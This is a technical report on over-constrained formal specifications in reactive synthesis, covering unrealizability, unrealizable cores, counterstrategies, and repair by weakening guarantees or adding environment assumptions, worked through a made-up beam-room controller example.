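# Over-constrained formal specifications: when stricter rules make a system less safe

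## Specifications, and the argument that stricter means safer

A formal specification is a precise statement, in mathematics or logic, of which behaviours of a system are acceptable. Engineers write specifications for circuits, communication protocols, robots and control software. In verification, they check whether an existing system meets the specification. In synthesis, a program constructs a system that meets it. Both depend on the specification being right, and Könighofer, Hofferek and Bloem, in *Debugging Formal Specifications*, describe two ways it can be wrong. A specification is incomplete if it allows systems that the designer does not want, and unsound if it rules out systems that the designer would accept.

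Designers fix an incomplete specification by adding constraints. In the workflow that Könighofer and colleagues propose, the designer simulates a system built from the specification, spots behaviour that should not have happened, and adds a rule that excludes it. After enough rounds, the rules may begin to exclude behaviour that the designer needs, and the specification is then over-constrained. Such a specification could make a system less safe, even though each added rule only removes behaviours. The intuition that stricter rules make a system safer is close to a theorem, and some definitions are needed to show where it falls short.

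### Traces and properties

These systems are reactive, meaning that they exchange signals with their environment indefinitely instead of producing one answer and stopping. The environment is everything outside the system that affects its inputs, such as users, sensors, other machines and the weather. In each discrete time step, the environment sets the inputs and then the system sets the outputs. The endless record of both is called a trace. *TempoBench* (2025) describes the exchange as an infinite two-player game, which the system wins if it has a way of choosing outputs that satisfies the specification for every sequence of inputs.

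*Fast Obligation Translation and Synthesis* (2026) gives the two standard conventions for how much the system knows when it chooses an output. Under Mealy semantics, an output may depend on all inputs up to and including the current step. Under Moore semantics, it may depend only on inputs from earlier steps, so the system cannot react to an input until the next step.

*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) defines a property as a set of infinite executions, which this report calls traces. A program has the property if every trace it can produce is in the set. Computer scientists sort properties into two basic kinds.

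A safety property states that something bad never happens. Formally, whenever a trace violates the property, some finite beginning of the trace already contains the violation, and no continuation can repair it. Mutual exclusion, for example, requires that two processes never use the same resource at once. If they do, an observer can point to the moment it happened.

A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. Formally, every finite beginning of an execution has some continuation that satisfies the property. Examples include termination and the requirement that every request eventually receives service. No finite observation can reveal a violation, because the good thing might still happen later.

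Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Given a property P, let C be the smallest safety property that contains it, and let L be the set of all traces except those in C but not in P. Then P is the intersection of C and L. L is a liveness property because every finite beginning has a continuation in L. If one had none, all its continuations would be in C but not in P, and removing them from C would leave a smaller safety property that still contained P, which contradicts the choice of C.

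"Safety" in this technical sense covers some requirements that have nothing to do with harm, such as serving a queue first-come-first-served, and leaves out some that lives depend on, such as an ambulance eventually arriving, which is a liveness property. Lamport (2024), in *A Science of Concurrent Programs*, observes that "a program that does nothing satisfies most safety properties", and recommends checking liveness partly for that reason. A slip in translating an intention into mathematics can rule out the very behaviours in which the program would have failed. The safety check then passes, but a liveness check may expose the slip.

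Linear temporal logic, which Amir Pnueli introduced for reasoning about programs in 1977, is a common language for writing such properties down. To the ordinary connectives ¬ (not), ∧ (and) and → (if … then) it adds operators for time, of which three are enough here:

- G p means that p holds now and at every later step ("always").
- F p means that p holds now or at some later step ("eventually").
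- X p means that p holds at the next step.

If r stands for a request and g for a grant, then G(r → X g) requires a grant in the step after every request. This is a safety property because any violation is evident one step after the request. Replacing X with F gives the liveness property G(r → F g), which requires that every request eventually be followed by a grant but sets no deadline. The operators can also be combined, as in GF r, which means that requests occur infinitely often.

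### Assumptions and guarantees

Few systems can do their job in every conceivable environment. A specification therefore usually has two parts. The assumptions state what the environment is taken to do. The guarantees state what the system must do, provided the assumptions hold. The whole has the form

assumptions → guarantees

and a system meets it if every trace the system can produce satisfies this implication.

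Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014), in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, give a small example of a specification that needs an assumption. An arbiter must answer each of two request lines in the same step, and must never issue both grants at once. No arbiter can comply if both requests arrive together, but assuming that they never do makes the task easy. The drawback comes from specifying that the assumptions imply the guarantees. Of the four cases that Bloem and colleagues tabulate, the only failure is the one where the assumptions hold and the guarantees do not. If the assumptions fail, the trace satisfies the specification whatever the system did.

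Tools that infer specifications without separating assumptions from guarantees tend to produce some that no system can meet. *Learning GR(1) Specifications from Traces* (Kouteili, Fishell and colleagues, 2026) compares programs that infer a specification from examples of good and bad traces. One of them, ATLAS, does not separate the two parts in its unrestricted setting, so a system built from its formula has to satisfy that formula whatever the inputs. From 60 specifications used in a synthesis competition, ATLAS recovered 18 formulas within the time limit, and no system could meet 9 of them. The paper's own tool, which keeps the two parts separate, recovered 38, each of which some system could meet. The two programs also search in different ways, so the separation may not explain the whole difference.

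That second tool uses a restricted form of temporal logic called GR(1), short for Generalized Reactivity of rank 1, which is common in the literature on synthesis. In GR(1), the assumptions and the guarantees each consist of a condition on the first step, conditions that must always hold (G), and conditions that must hold infinitely often (GF). Researchers accept the restriction because the time for synthesis from unrestricted temporal logic can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula. For GR(1), it grows polynomially with the number of states in the game between system and environment.

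A system can meet a specification of this form and still not do what the designer wanted. In *Realizability Is Not Enough*, Conner, Luzier and colleagues (2026) synthesized supervisors for robots, which are controllers that decide which capability (perception, motion planning, flight) to activate next and what to do when one fails. With one version of the rules for retrying failed actions, the synthesis tool could return a supervisor that satisfied the specification but entered a cycle from which it could never reach its goal. They now run a separate audit on each synthesized strategy, and their software does not turn a strategy into an executable controller if the audit confirms such a defect.

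In some proposals for AI safety, the claim that a system is safe depends entirely on its specification. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) describe an architecture with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof or a probability bound showing that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The paper uses "safety" broadly, to mean the most important requirements of any kind. Because harm is hard to define, it discusses the option of a "conservative" specification, which is sufficient for safety but stricter than safety requires. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency funds work in this tradition. Its programme director, Ammann, expects in *Safeguarded AI* that as AI takes over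 the proving, trust will come to depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people will have to audit carefully.

### An illustration: the beam room

The following example is made up, and small enough to check by hand. A room holds a dangerous beam, of the kind found in radiotherapy or materials testing. Its controller receives two inputs: s is true when someone requests a start, and f is true when the fire alarm sounds. It sets two outputs: b is true when the beam is on, and u is true when the door is unlocked. Outputs may react to inputs in the same step, which is the Mealy convention. There are three guarantees:

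- G1: G(b → ¬u). Whenever the beam is on, the door is locked.
- G2: G(f → u). Whenever the alarm sounds, the door is unlocked.
- G3: G(s ∧ ¬f → b). Whenever someone requests a start and no alarm sounds, the beam is on.

The specification has no assumptions, so the controller has to handle every pattern of requests and alarms, including an alarm that never stops. A simple controller does this by setting u = f and b = s ∧ ¬f, which means it unlocks the door exactly when the alarm sounds and runs the beam exactly when there is a request and no alarm. Since this controller has no memory, checking the four possible combinations of inputs covers every step of every trace.

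| Start request s | Alarm f | Beam b | Door unlocked u | Why G1, G2 and G3 hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | off | no | G1, G2 and G3 all have a false "if" part |
| yes | no | on | no | The beam is on as G3 requires, and the door is locked as G1 requires |
| no | yes | off | yes | The door is unlocked as G2 requires, and the beam is off |
| yes | yes | off | yes | The alarm cancels the duty in G3, and G2 holds as in the row above |

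G1 protects people from the beam, G2 protects them from fire, and G3 makes the room useful. Without G3, a controller that left the beam off and the door open forever would meet the specification, which is Lamport's program that does nothing. All three are safety properties in the technical sense. G3 qualifies because if the beam stays off when someone requests a start and no alarm is sounding, that step violates G3 and no later step can undo the violation.

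The same-step convention matters because no controller could satisfy G1, G2 and G3 together if it had to choose its outputs before seeing the current inputs. An alarm could sound at any step, so the controller would have to keep the door unlocked at all times to satisfy G2. It would then have to keep the beam off at all times to satisfy G1, and the first start request without an alarm would lead it to violate G3.

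### The argument and its five premises

Tightening a specification means changing it with the aim of accepting fewer system behaviours. In the beam room, a controller that sets u = f and b = ¬f meets all three guarantees, but it runs the beam whenever there is no alarm, even if nobody asked for it. A designer could add the rule G(b → s), which allows the beam to be on only when there is a request. The controller from the table still satisfies the specification, but the one that runs the beam unasked no longer does.

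The general argument for making a specification stricter is that every system that meets the new specification also meets the old one. This holds if the new specification implies the old one, meaning that the old one accepts every trace the new one accepts.

This inference is valid, and the proof takes two lines in the terms of Alpern and Schneider. If a system meets the new specification, that specification accepts all of the system's traces. The old specification accepts every trace that the new one accepts, so it accepts the system's traces too. The proof holds for any kind of system, and for both safety and liveness properties. Much of formal methods rests on the same step. Lamport calls one property stronger than another if every behaviour that satisfies the first satisfies the second, and he treats the claim that a detailed program implements an abstract one as an implication between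 two formulas. Any property proved of the abstract program then holds for the detailed one.

So any system that meets the tightened specification excludes every hazard the old one excluded. People usually want to conclude that the system is now safer, but that is a claim about a particular machine in a particular place, with people around it. The valid argument is only about sets of traces, so it needs five more premises to support that conclusion.

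1. **Some system can meet the new specification.** The argument covers every system that meets it. If there are none, the argument remains true and protects nobody.

2. **The strengthening falls on the guarantees, not the assumptions, and the proof exercises them.** Stronger guarantees make the implication stronger. Stronger assumptions make it weaker, because they shrink the set of traces on which the system owes anything, so a specification can gain a constraint and become easier to meet. And a stronger guarantee adds no protection if a verifier can report success without the new requirement having made any difference to the result.

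3. **A permitted action exists in every state the system reaches.** Many controllers choose their next action afresh at each moment, from among those that the constraints allow. If such a controller arrives in a state where the constraints allow nothing, its behaviour depends on whatever fallback its designers provided, and the specification may not cover that.

4. **The specification counts the harm of not acting.** G2 does this in the beam room, by treating a locked door during a fire as a violation. Had the designer written only G1, then G(¬u), a door that stays locked for ever, would have been a perfectly good tightening of it, and would have trapped anyone inside when the alarm went off. The choice of baseline can hide the same omission. One form of specification that Ammann mentions sets an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome relative to doing nothing. A system that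 does nothing meets any such limit automatically, however much harm it could have prevented.

5. **People do not respond by moving to something less safe.** The traces in the argument all belong to the system that the specification describes. If the new rules make the beam room slow to use, staff may take their work to an older room that has no interlock on the door. The controller in the new room would go on meeting every one of its guarantees while injuries in the building went up.

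## Specifications that no system can meet

A single added rule can break premise 1, that some system can meet the new specification. Suppose the beam needs two steps to deliver a usable dose, so the designer of the beam room adds a fourth guarantee:

- G4: G(s ∧ ¬f → X b). Whenever someone requests a start and no alarm sounds, the beam is on in the next step.

Someone requests a start, and the alarm sounds one step later. In that second step, G4 requires the beam to be on and G2 requires the door to be unlocked. G1 forbids this combination, so no controller can meet the specification.

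Many sequences of events still meet the specification. If there are no requests or alarms, an idle beam behind a locked door satisfies all four guarantees. So does a beam that runs continuously through an endless series of requests, as long as the alarm never sounds. The specification is therefore satisfiable, which requires only that at least one sequence of events meets it. But it is not realizable, because no system can guarantee that it will be met whatever the environment does.

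An unsatisfiable specification has a more basic fault, because no trace satisfies it, whatever the inputs are. Suppose a designer keeps G1 but also requires that the door always be unlocked (G u) and that the beam come on infinitely often (GF b). Whenever the beam comes on, G1 requires the door to be locked and G u requires it to be unlocked, so no trace satisfies all three formulas.

Finding one acceptable trace is therefore weak evidence that a specification is sound. Könighofer, Hofferek and Bloem report in *Debugging Unrealizable Specifications with Model-Based Diagnosis* that, in their work on hardware, mistakes often lead to specifications that are satisfiable but unrealizable.

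### Synthesis as a game

In the game between environment and system, the order of the moves matters. Writing x₀, x₁, … for the inputs and y₀, y₁, … for the outputs, a specification is realizable if

∀x₀ ∃y₀ ∀x₁ ∃y₁ ∀x₂ ∃y₂ … the trace (x₀, y₀)(x₁, y₁)(x₂, y₂)… satisfies it.

Satisfiability replaces every ∀ with ∃, as if the inputs could be chosen to suit the system. A condition of intermediate strength, ∀x₀ ∀x₁ … ∃y₀ ∃y₁ …, puts all the inputs first and requires only that every complete input trace have some acceptable output trace. That would be enough for a controller that had every input in advance, but a real one must commit to y₀ before it receives x₁. The beam room provides a case at each level.

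| Specification | Some acceptable trace exists | Every input trace has an acceptable output trace | Some system complies |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 with G u and GF b | no | no | no |
| G1 to G4 | yes | no | no |
| G1 to G3, outputs chosen before the current inputs arrive | yes | yes | no |
| G1 to G3, outputs chosen after the current inputs arrive | yes | yes | yes |

A controller that has to choose its outputs before receiving its inputs fails only because it does not have those inputs in advance. With G4 in the specification, it would fail even if it had them, because the request itself requires the beam to run, regardless of what the controller did.

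In games of this kind, either the system or the environment always has a winning strategy. A winning strategy for the environment is called a counterstrategy, and it forces every possible system to break the specification. A tool can therefore show that a specification is unrealizable by producing a counterstrategy, which is stronger evidence than a failed search for a system.

Solvers find the winner by working backwards from losing states. In the beam room game with G4, a player needs to remember only whether the previous step contained a start request without an alarm. The state is "due" if it did and "idle" otherwise. The game begins in "idle".

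1. In "due", the environment can sound the alarm, and no output then satisfies G1, G2 and G4. The environment wins from "due".
2. In "idle", the environment can request a start without an alarm. The game moves to "due" whatever the controller outputs, so the environment wins from "idle" as well.
3. No states remain to add. The starting state is among those from which the environment wins, so the specification is unrealizable.

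Guarantees of the form GF p complicate the calculation because no single step violates them. The solver has to find where one side can force visits to certain states again and again, which it does by nesting several such backward calculations.

Pnueli and Rosner showed in 1989 that any algorithm for deciding whether a system can meet a specification in unrestricted temporal logic takes doubly exponential time in the worst case. The standard construction first translates the formula into an automaton, a machine that reads traces and accepts or rejects them, which can be exponentially larger than the formula. The automaton may guess what will happen later, but a player cannot, so the construction must remove the guessing, which can cause a second exponential increase in size.

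GR(1) avoids the general translation. For a game with N states, m assumptions and n guarantees of the "infinitely often" kind, a solver needs on the order of m·n·N² steps, each of which handles a whole set of states at once. N can double with every Boolean signal, so large specifications still require a lot of computation. Some common requirements must be rewritten into GR(1) form. For G(r → F g), for instance, a tool can add a variable that records whether a request is pending and then require that there is infinitely often no pending request.

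### How tools find and present a counterstrategy

The counterstrategy for the beam room is to request a start without an alarm, then sound the alarm, whatever the controller outputs. Könighofer and colleagues call such a fixed series of inputs a countertrace. *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields* (2025) calls a fixed series of moves up to some length an "unconditional" strategy, and looks for such strategies to explain why no shield can exist for a given specification. A shield is a component that corrects another controller's outputs when they would break a safety rule. The beam room counterstrategy is an unconditional strategy of length two.

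Some unrealizable specifications have no countertrace. Könighofer and colleagues give the example of an output y that must always equal the next value of an input x. For any fixed series of inputs, the same series shifted by one step is a correct series of outputs. The environment can win only by waiting for y and then setting the next x to the opposite value.

To win under a GR(1) specification, the environment has to satisfy each of its assumptions infinitely often and, from some point on, keep the system from fulfilling some guarantee. Könighofer and colleagues build a counterstrategy whose memory holds two entries, the assumption to satisfy next and the guarantee to block. The backward calculation has already sorted the environment's winning states into layers. In the innermost layer, the environment can keep cycling through its assumptions without the blocked guarantee ever being fulfilled.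 In an outer layer, the system may still fulfil the blocked guarantee, but the environment can then force the game into a layer further in and choose again what to block. There are finitely many layers, so some guarantee is eventually blocked for good.

A counterstrategy that reacts to outputs is hard for a person to read, so the tool tries to reduce it to a countertrace, which is a single fixed sequence of inputs. The tool tracks every state the game could be in after the inputs so far and looks for an input that the counterstrategy allows in all of them. When the set of possible states repeats, the inputs can repeat too, and the countertrace is complete. This method can miss a countertrace that exists, but an exact search could take exponentially longer.

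The engineer then plays against the result. The tool supplies the inputs, and the engineer tries to supply outputs that meet the specification but always loses. Könighofer and colleagues chose this format because the engineer presumably has in mind a system that ought to work, and losing with it shows where it fails.

The researchers tested the approach on 30 faulty versions of two hardware specifications, one for a bus arbiter and one for a buffer between several senders and two receivers. The largest had 6,004 properties over 218 signals. The planted error was an added guarantee in 24 versions and a missing assumption in the other 6. All 30 were satisfiable, so a check for a single acceptable trace would have passed every one. The tool found a countertrace in 60% of cases, and in 80% after it had cut the specification down to the conflicting guarantees. Because the researchers planted the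 errors and used only unrealizable versions, the results do not measure how often an extra guarantee makes a specification unrealizable in practice.

### Unrealizable cores

Cutting a specification down in this way produces an unrealizable core, which is a set of guarantees that no system can meet together, but that some system could meet if any one of them were removed. The same specification may have another core with fewer guarantees.

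In the beam room, the core is {G1, G2, G4}. Without G1, a controller could keep the beam on and the door unlocked forever. Without G2, it could keep the beam on and the door locked forever. Without G4, the controller from the original example works. These three controllers also satisfy G3, so every core must contain G1, G2 and G4, which means {G1, G2, G4} is the only core.

G3 is not in the core because the request triggers G4 whether or not the beam came on in the first step. If the designer had instead written G4 as G(b → X b), which keeps the beam on once it starts, G3 would be in the core, because without G3 a controller could comply by never starting the beam.

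Core-finding tools rely on the fact that adding a guarantee to an unrealizable specification never makes it realizable. A tool can therefore discard guarantees in bulk. One method, delta debugging, splits the guarantees into two halves and checks each half alone. If one half is unrealizable, the tool discards the other and repeats the process on the half it kept. If neither is, it splits the guarantees into smaller parts and checks each part alone, as well as what remains when that part is removed. It stops when removing any single guarantee would make the rest realizable.

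Maoz and Shalom, in *Unrealizable Cores for Reactive Systems Specifications*, speed this up for GR(1) with an algorithm called QuickCore, which treats the three kinds of guarantee in order of cost:

1. It checks whether the specification is unrealizable even without its "infinitely often" guarantees. If so, it drops them all, along with the assumptions of the same kind. If not, it uses delta debugging to find a minimal set of them that preserves the conflict.
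2. It reduces the "always" guarantees in the same way. These checks run faster because few "infinitely often" guarantees remain.
3. It computes once the set of states from which the system can win, and uses that result to test each guarantee about the first step.

Their running example is a lift with three floors. The specification requires the lift to start on the first floor, move at most one floor at a time, not move up unless someone has pressed a button, eventually answer every request, and visit every floor infinitely often. QuickCore finds that three of these guarantees conflict: starting on the first floor, not moving up without a request, and visiting the second floor infinitely often. If nobody ever presses a button, the lift can never leave the first floor.

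That core is one of six in the specification. Another consists of the ban on moving up without a request and the requirements to visit the first and third floors infinitely often. These rules conflict wherever the lift starts. If an engineer repaired only the core that QuickCore reported, for example by letting the lift start on the second floor, the specification would still be unrealizable.

Maoz and Shalom use an algorithm called Punch to find all the cores. It finds one core, then removes that core's members from the full specification one at a time, checking each time whether the rest is realizable. If it is, the removed member belongs to every core. If not, the rest contains another core, and Punch searches there. In the lift, only the ban on moving up without a request belongs to all six cores, so it is the only guarantee whose repair alone could make the specification realizable.

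Maoz and Shalom tested both algorithms on specifications for Lego robots that third-year computer science students had written. Of 227 specifications, 40 were unrealizable, and 28 of those had more than one core. Fourteen had at least five cores, nine at least ten, and four at least a hundred. A core typically contained about 5 of 25 guarantees. On the student specifications that took ordinary delta debugging more than 100 seconds, QuickCore took about 1.5% as long, though it was sometimes slower on the very easy ones. Punch found every core within ten minutes for 36 of the 40, but it finished at most 6 of 30 artificially enlarged hardware specifications.

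The students had no earlier experience with temporal logic, so professional engineers may produce fewer conflicts, or different ones. Maoz and Shalom also did not test whether people find the reported cores helpful. But 70% of the unrealizable specifications had several cores, so a tool that reports only one will often lead its user to make a repair that is not enough on its own to fix the specification.

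Könighofer and colleagues deal with this by computing diagnoses, which are minimal sets of guarantees that include at least one member of every core. In one of their examples, a controller decides when two philosophers may eat. They must not eat at the same time, and neither may go hungry forever. The specification is realizable, but in a simulation one of them eats poisoned food. The user adds a rule that nobody eats if the food is always poisoned. This makes the specification unrealizable, because the environment can keep both philosophers hungry and the food poisoned.

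Each of the two cores pairs the new rule with the duty to feed one of the philosophers, so weakening one feeding duty leaves the other conflict in place. A repair must change either the new rule or both feeding duties, for instance by cancelling them when the food is poisoned. In the hardware tests, diagnoses left 37% fewer single suspects than cores did, but computing them took 4.7 times as long.

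### Repair by weakening guarantees

The beam room has one core with three members, so deleting any one of them makes the specification realizable. A realizability check therefore gives the same answer for all three deletions, although their effects differ. Deleting G1 allows the beam to run with the door unlocked, deleting G2 allows the door to be locked during a fire, and deleting G4 loses some usable doses.

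Weakening a guarantee usually loses less than deleting it. The designer could replace G4 with G(s ∧ ¬f → X(b ∨ f)), which requires the beam to be on at the next step unless the alarm sounds then. A controller can meet this together with G1, G2 and G3 by unlocking the door exactly when the alarm sounds, and running the beam when there is no alarm and a start request came without an alarm in this step or the previous one. The designer could also keep G4 and assume that an alarm never follows a start, but this only changes what the controller is required to do. *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (2008) similarly makes an unrealizable specification realizable by assuming that nobody ever cancels a request.

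Duties without a deadline need a different kind of exception. *The Challenges in Specifying and Explaining Synthesized Implementations of Reactive Systems* (2019) weakens them with the "weak until" operator, W. The formula p W q means that p holds until q does, or forever if q never does. The paper replaces a duty to answer request r₁ eventually with G(r₁ → (¬a ∨ g₂) W g₁). The grant g₁ may now come late or never, but at every step until then, either the signal a must be off or the other client must have its grant, g₂.

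Designers of a specification with many guarantees can rank them by how critical they are, and so decide in advance which to relax if the system cannot meet them all. Dimitrova, Ghasemi and Topcu (2018), in *Maximum Realizability for Linear Temporal Logic Specifications*, divide a specification into a hard part, which the system must satisfy, and desirable properties, which it satisfies as well as it can. In the beam room, G1 and G2 would be hard, and G3 and G4 desirable.

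Methods differ in how they measure "as well as it can". Some keep as many desirable properties as possible and drop the rest. *Reactive Synthesis with Maximum Realizability of Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) instead relaxes the properties and returns the best relaxation as a new temporal formula, so an engineer can see what was given up. *DCSYNTH* (2017) uses a strict order of priority. In its example of an arbiter with four clients, answering client 1 ranks above answering client 2, and so on. When more requests arrived at once in a simulation than the assumptions allowed, the controller still met as many requirements as it could.

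A specification may also need repair after deployment, when the environment does something that the assumptions ruled out. In *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation*, a preprint from September, Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel (2026) study how to accommodate the new behaviour while weakening the guarantees as little as possible.

Their opening example is an arbiter that controls access to a bus, a shared channel between parts of a chip. The arbiter must eventually answer each of two clients, never grant access to both at once, and grant nothing while it is inactive. The designers assumed that it would always be active, and then someone deactivated it. An earlier repair method by Buckworth and colleagues produced a realizable specification, but it deleted both that assumption and the rule against granting access while inactive.

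Georgescu and colleagues point out that the loss was unnecessary. Weakening the assumption from "always active" (G a) to "active infinitely often" (GF a) is enough, because the arbiter can then wait until it is active again and still meet all its guarantees. The earlier method missed this repair because it did not try changing an "always" condition into an "infinitely often" one and stopped at the first repair that worked. The new method learns weaker versions of individual formulas and compares several repairs. In the paper's case studies, it found repairs that kept every original guarantee, and it consistently outperformed a procedure that could only delete formulas.

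The paper also includes a conflict with no such painless solution. A mine pump must run when the water is high and must stay off when there is methane, because the pump could set off an explosion. The designers assumed that high water and methane would never occur together, but they did. One repair keeps the rule about water and the other keeps the rule about methane. Neither rule implies the other, so the paper's criteria give no reason to choose either repair. If high water, methane and the pump are written as a, b and c, the formulas do not show that methane is explosive. Georgescu and colleagues therefore pass both repairs to someone who knows the mine.

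Rather than keep only one rule, that person could require the pump to run when the water is high and there is no methane. This keeps all of the methane rule and most of the water rule. It has the same form as the exception that repaired G4, and in both cases someone had to decide which danger takes priority.

### What an engineer sees when synthesis fails

A standard synthesis tool given an unrealizable specification returns "unrealizable". Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues observe that it does not also produce a system that meets the guarantees whenever possible. The tools described above can also give the engineer the conflicting guarantees, a series of inputs that defeats every system, and a list of places where a repair could work.

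All of this depends on the tool finishing. If it runs out of time, the engineer cannot tell an impossible specification from a difficult one. The problem is worse for tools that search through candidate programs, because they may search forever when no correct program exists.

*Accelerating Protocol Synthesis and Detecting Unrealizability with Interpretation Reduction* (Egolf and Tripakis, 2025) addresses this for distributed protocols, the rules by which several computers coordinate. The user supplies a protocol with gaps, and the tool looks for expressions to fill them. A problem is "unrealizable" if no way of filling the gaps meets the specification. The tool groups together expressions that give the same values in the situations it has met so far. For example, x and x + x belong to the same group if x has been 0 in all of those situations. Under conditions that held in all the paper's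 tests, the number of groups is finite, so the tool can try one expression from each and then stop. It recognised five times as many unrealizable problems as the best earlier tool.

Large reasoning models, language models that work through long intermediate steps before answering, now solve many problems on which specialised tools run out of time. *Natural Synthesis* (May 2026) tested two of them on the 1,586 specifications from the 2025 reactive synthesis competition. The model had to write either a circuit that met the specification or a circuit that acted as the environment and made every system violate it. A model checker, a program that examines every possible execution, then checked the answer. If it found an error, it returned an execution showing it, and the reasoning model tried again.

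| Method | Specifications solved, of 1,586 |
|---|---|
| ltlsynt, the winner of the competition | 1,297 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, first attempt | 1,193 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, after two rounds of correction | 1,355 |
| GPT-5.5, first attempt | 1,392 |
| GPT-5.5, after two rounds of correction | 1,467 |

Of the 1,392 specifications that GPT-5.5 solved at the first attempt, 752 were unrealizable. An engineer does not have to trust the model on these, because each answer includes a strategy for the environment that the model checker has verified. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.5 solved only 123. The "don't know" outcome has become much rarer for competition problems, although 119 specifications were still not shown to be either realizable or unrealizable, and the worst-case complexity of synthesis is unchanged.

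An unrealizable specification does little harm if a tool catches it, because the tool produces no controller and the engineer learns of the conflict before anything is installed. The danger is greater when people write the controller by hand and never check whether the specification is realizable. A handwritten controller for G1 to G4 would pass every test in which the alarm does not sound one step after a start. When the alarm does sound at that step, the controller will leave the beam on with the door open, lock the door during a fire or cut the dose short, depending on how the programmer happened to write the code.

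## Assumptions that make a specification too easy to satisfy

The designer of an unrealizable specification can add an assumption about the environment instead of weakening a guarantee. The specification then looks stricter because it has one more constraint, but more systems satisfy it than before. This is why Premise 2 requires any strengthening to be made to the guarantees.

If the new assumptions A′ imply the old assumptions A, then A → G implies A′ → G, where G is the guarantees. At the extreme, if no trace can satisfy the assumptions, every trace satisfies the specification, so any system complies, including one that does nothing.

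In the beam room, the designer could keep G1 to G4 and add an assumption:

- A1: G(s ∧ ¬f → X ¬f). The alarm never sounds in the step after a start request made without an alarm.

The specification is now realizable. A controller can unlock the door exactly when the alarm sounds and run the beam at all other times. But suppose someone requests a start and a fire sets off the alarm one step later. This permanently violates A1, and from that step on the controller may do anything. It may keep the beam on while the alarm sounds and never unlock the door.

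Weakening G4 to exempt steps in which the alarm sounds avoids this. On traces where A1 holds, the weakened G4 requires exactly what the original does, so the two repairs differ only when an alarm follows a start. In that case, G2 still applies under the weakened G4 and the door must open, whereas the specification with A1 requires nothing. *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* and later work on repair treat added assumptions as a normal way to complete a specification, which they often are. But *Robustness in the presence of liveness* argues that when assumptions fail, a system should still fulfil its guarantees as well as it can, and that users should not have to specify the right response to every possible environment.

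### Inferring assumptions from counterstrategies

Designers often have only a rough model of the environment, so they easily leave out assumptions that a system needs. Alur, Moarref and Topcu, in *Counter-Strategy Guided Refinement of GR(1) Temporal Logic Specifications*, automate the search for the missing ones. Their method and several others follow the same loop:

1. Check whether the specification is realizable. If it is not, compute a counterstrategy.
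2. Find a formula that is true of every trace the counterstrategy can produce.
3. Add the negation of that formula as an assumption. The environment can no longer follow the counterstrategy without breaking an assumption.
4. Check the new specification, and repeat if it has a counterstrategy of its own.

The methods differ mainly in how they find the formula. In Li, Dworkin and Seshia's 2011 approach, the user writes templates, which are temporal formulas with blanks. The tool fills the blanks with signals or their negations and looks for a formula that is true of the counterstrategy. The number of candidates grows exponentially with the number of signals, and most candidates are false.

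Alur and colleagues derive the templates from the counterstrategy. Their tool reduces it to a graph of states and searches the graph for patterns that every run follows, such as "every run visits this state" or "every run eventually stays within these states". It then replaces each state with the inputs the environment chooses there, keeping only signals the user has selected. The negated patterns have the form GR(1) requires and become candidate assumptions. The tool discards any candidate that contradicts the existing assumptions, since a contradiction would make the specification trivially realizable.

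In the beam room counterstrategy, someone requests a start in a state where the alarm is silent, and the alarm sounds in the next state. Every run passes from the first state to the second, and negating that pattern gives A1. The tool can also negate the pattern that every run visits a given one of these two states. If the user has selected only the signal f for patterns of this kind, the state with the alarm gives G ¬f, meaning that the alarm never sounds, and the state without it gives G f, meaning that the alarm always sounds. Each of the three assumptions is consistent and makes G1 to G4 realizable, so all three pass the tool's logical checks.

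Similar candidates appear in the paper's case studies. In one, the researchers took the specification of an on-chip bus and removed the assumption that the bus is ready infinitely often. The tool recovered that assumption after generating five candidates. It also proposed a pair of assumptions that together imply that one of the bus's clients makes no requests after the first step, which makes the specification easier to satisfy because the arbiter has few or no requests from that client to serve. Alur and colleagues leave the choice among candidates to the user, and note that an assumption may make a specification realizable without matching the design intent.

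They also tested the lift from the previous section, which cannot visit every floor infinitely often if nobody presses a button. The tool produced two possible repairs. One assumes that someone presses a button infinitely often, and the other assumes that someone presses a button after every step without a request. The second assumption implies the first, so it constrains the environment more.

If the lift's users stop pressing buttons forever, its controller no longer has to visit every floor. It must still obey its safety rules, such as moving at most one floor at a time, because at every step users might start pressing buttons again, so the assumption could still hold. A1 is a more dangerous kind of assumption to add because it can fail at a definite moment, unlike an assumption that something happens infinitely often.

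Later methods rely less on the user. Cavezza and Alrajeh (2016), in *Interpolation-Based GR(1) Assumptions Refinement*, argue that a user who must select the relevant signals is in effect guessing the cause of the problem, and that a wrong guess constrains the environment needlessly. Their tool instead computes a Craig interpolant from the contradiction between the counterstrategy and the guarantees in an unrealizable core. The interpolant is a formula that shows why the two sides contradict each other and contains only signals they share, so the resulting assumptions concern the actual conflict. In their case studies, the method produced weaker assumptions than earlier methods and solved some problems that those methods could not.

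*Symbolic Repairs for GR(1) Specifications* (Maoz, Ringert and Shalom, 2019) presents two repair algorithms that work on sets of states rather than individual states. Both are sound, so any repair they return makes the specification realizable. The first uses a compact form of the counterstrategy and can suggest many repairs, but it may fail to find one even when one exists. The second works directly from the specification and is complete, but it suggests only one repair. An engineer who wants to compare several repairs with what happens on site may therefore prefer the first algorithm.

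Researchers generally prefer the weakest sufficient assumption because it excludes the fewest environments. In *A Weakness Measure for GR(1) Formulae*, Cavezza, Alrajeh and György note that people usually compare assumptions by implication, which cannot rank two assumptions if neither implies the other. They propose a measure of weakness for GR(1) formulas instead.

However, an assumption's weakness is a poor guide to its safety. Any assumption about the inputs that makes G1 to G4 realizable must exclude an alarm just after a start, and A1 excludes nothing else. A1 is therefore the weakest such assumption, yet it still removes every protection in the one fire that the designer overlooked.

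### Systems that win by breaking their environment

With A1, the controller escapes its duties only if an alarm happens to follow a start. Other assumptions let a system bring about the violation itself. Suppose that staff test the beam room's alarm regularly, from a panel inside the room that they can reach only if the door was unlocked in the previous step. The designer forgets that a fire can also set off the alarm, and writes two assumptions:

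- A2: G(¬u → X ¬f). If the door is locked, the alarm does not sound in the next step.
- A3: GF f. The alarm sounds infinitely often.

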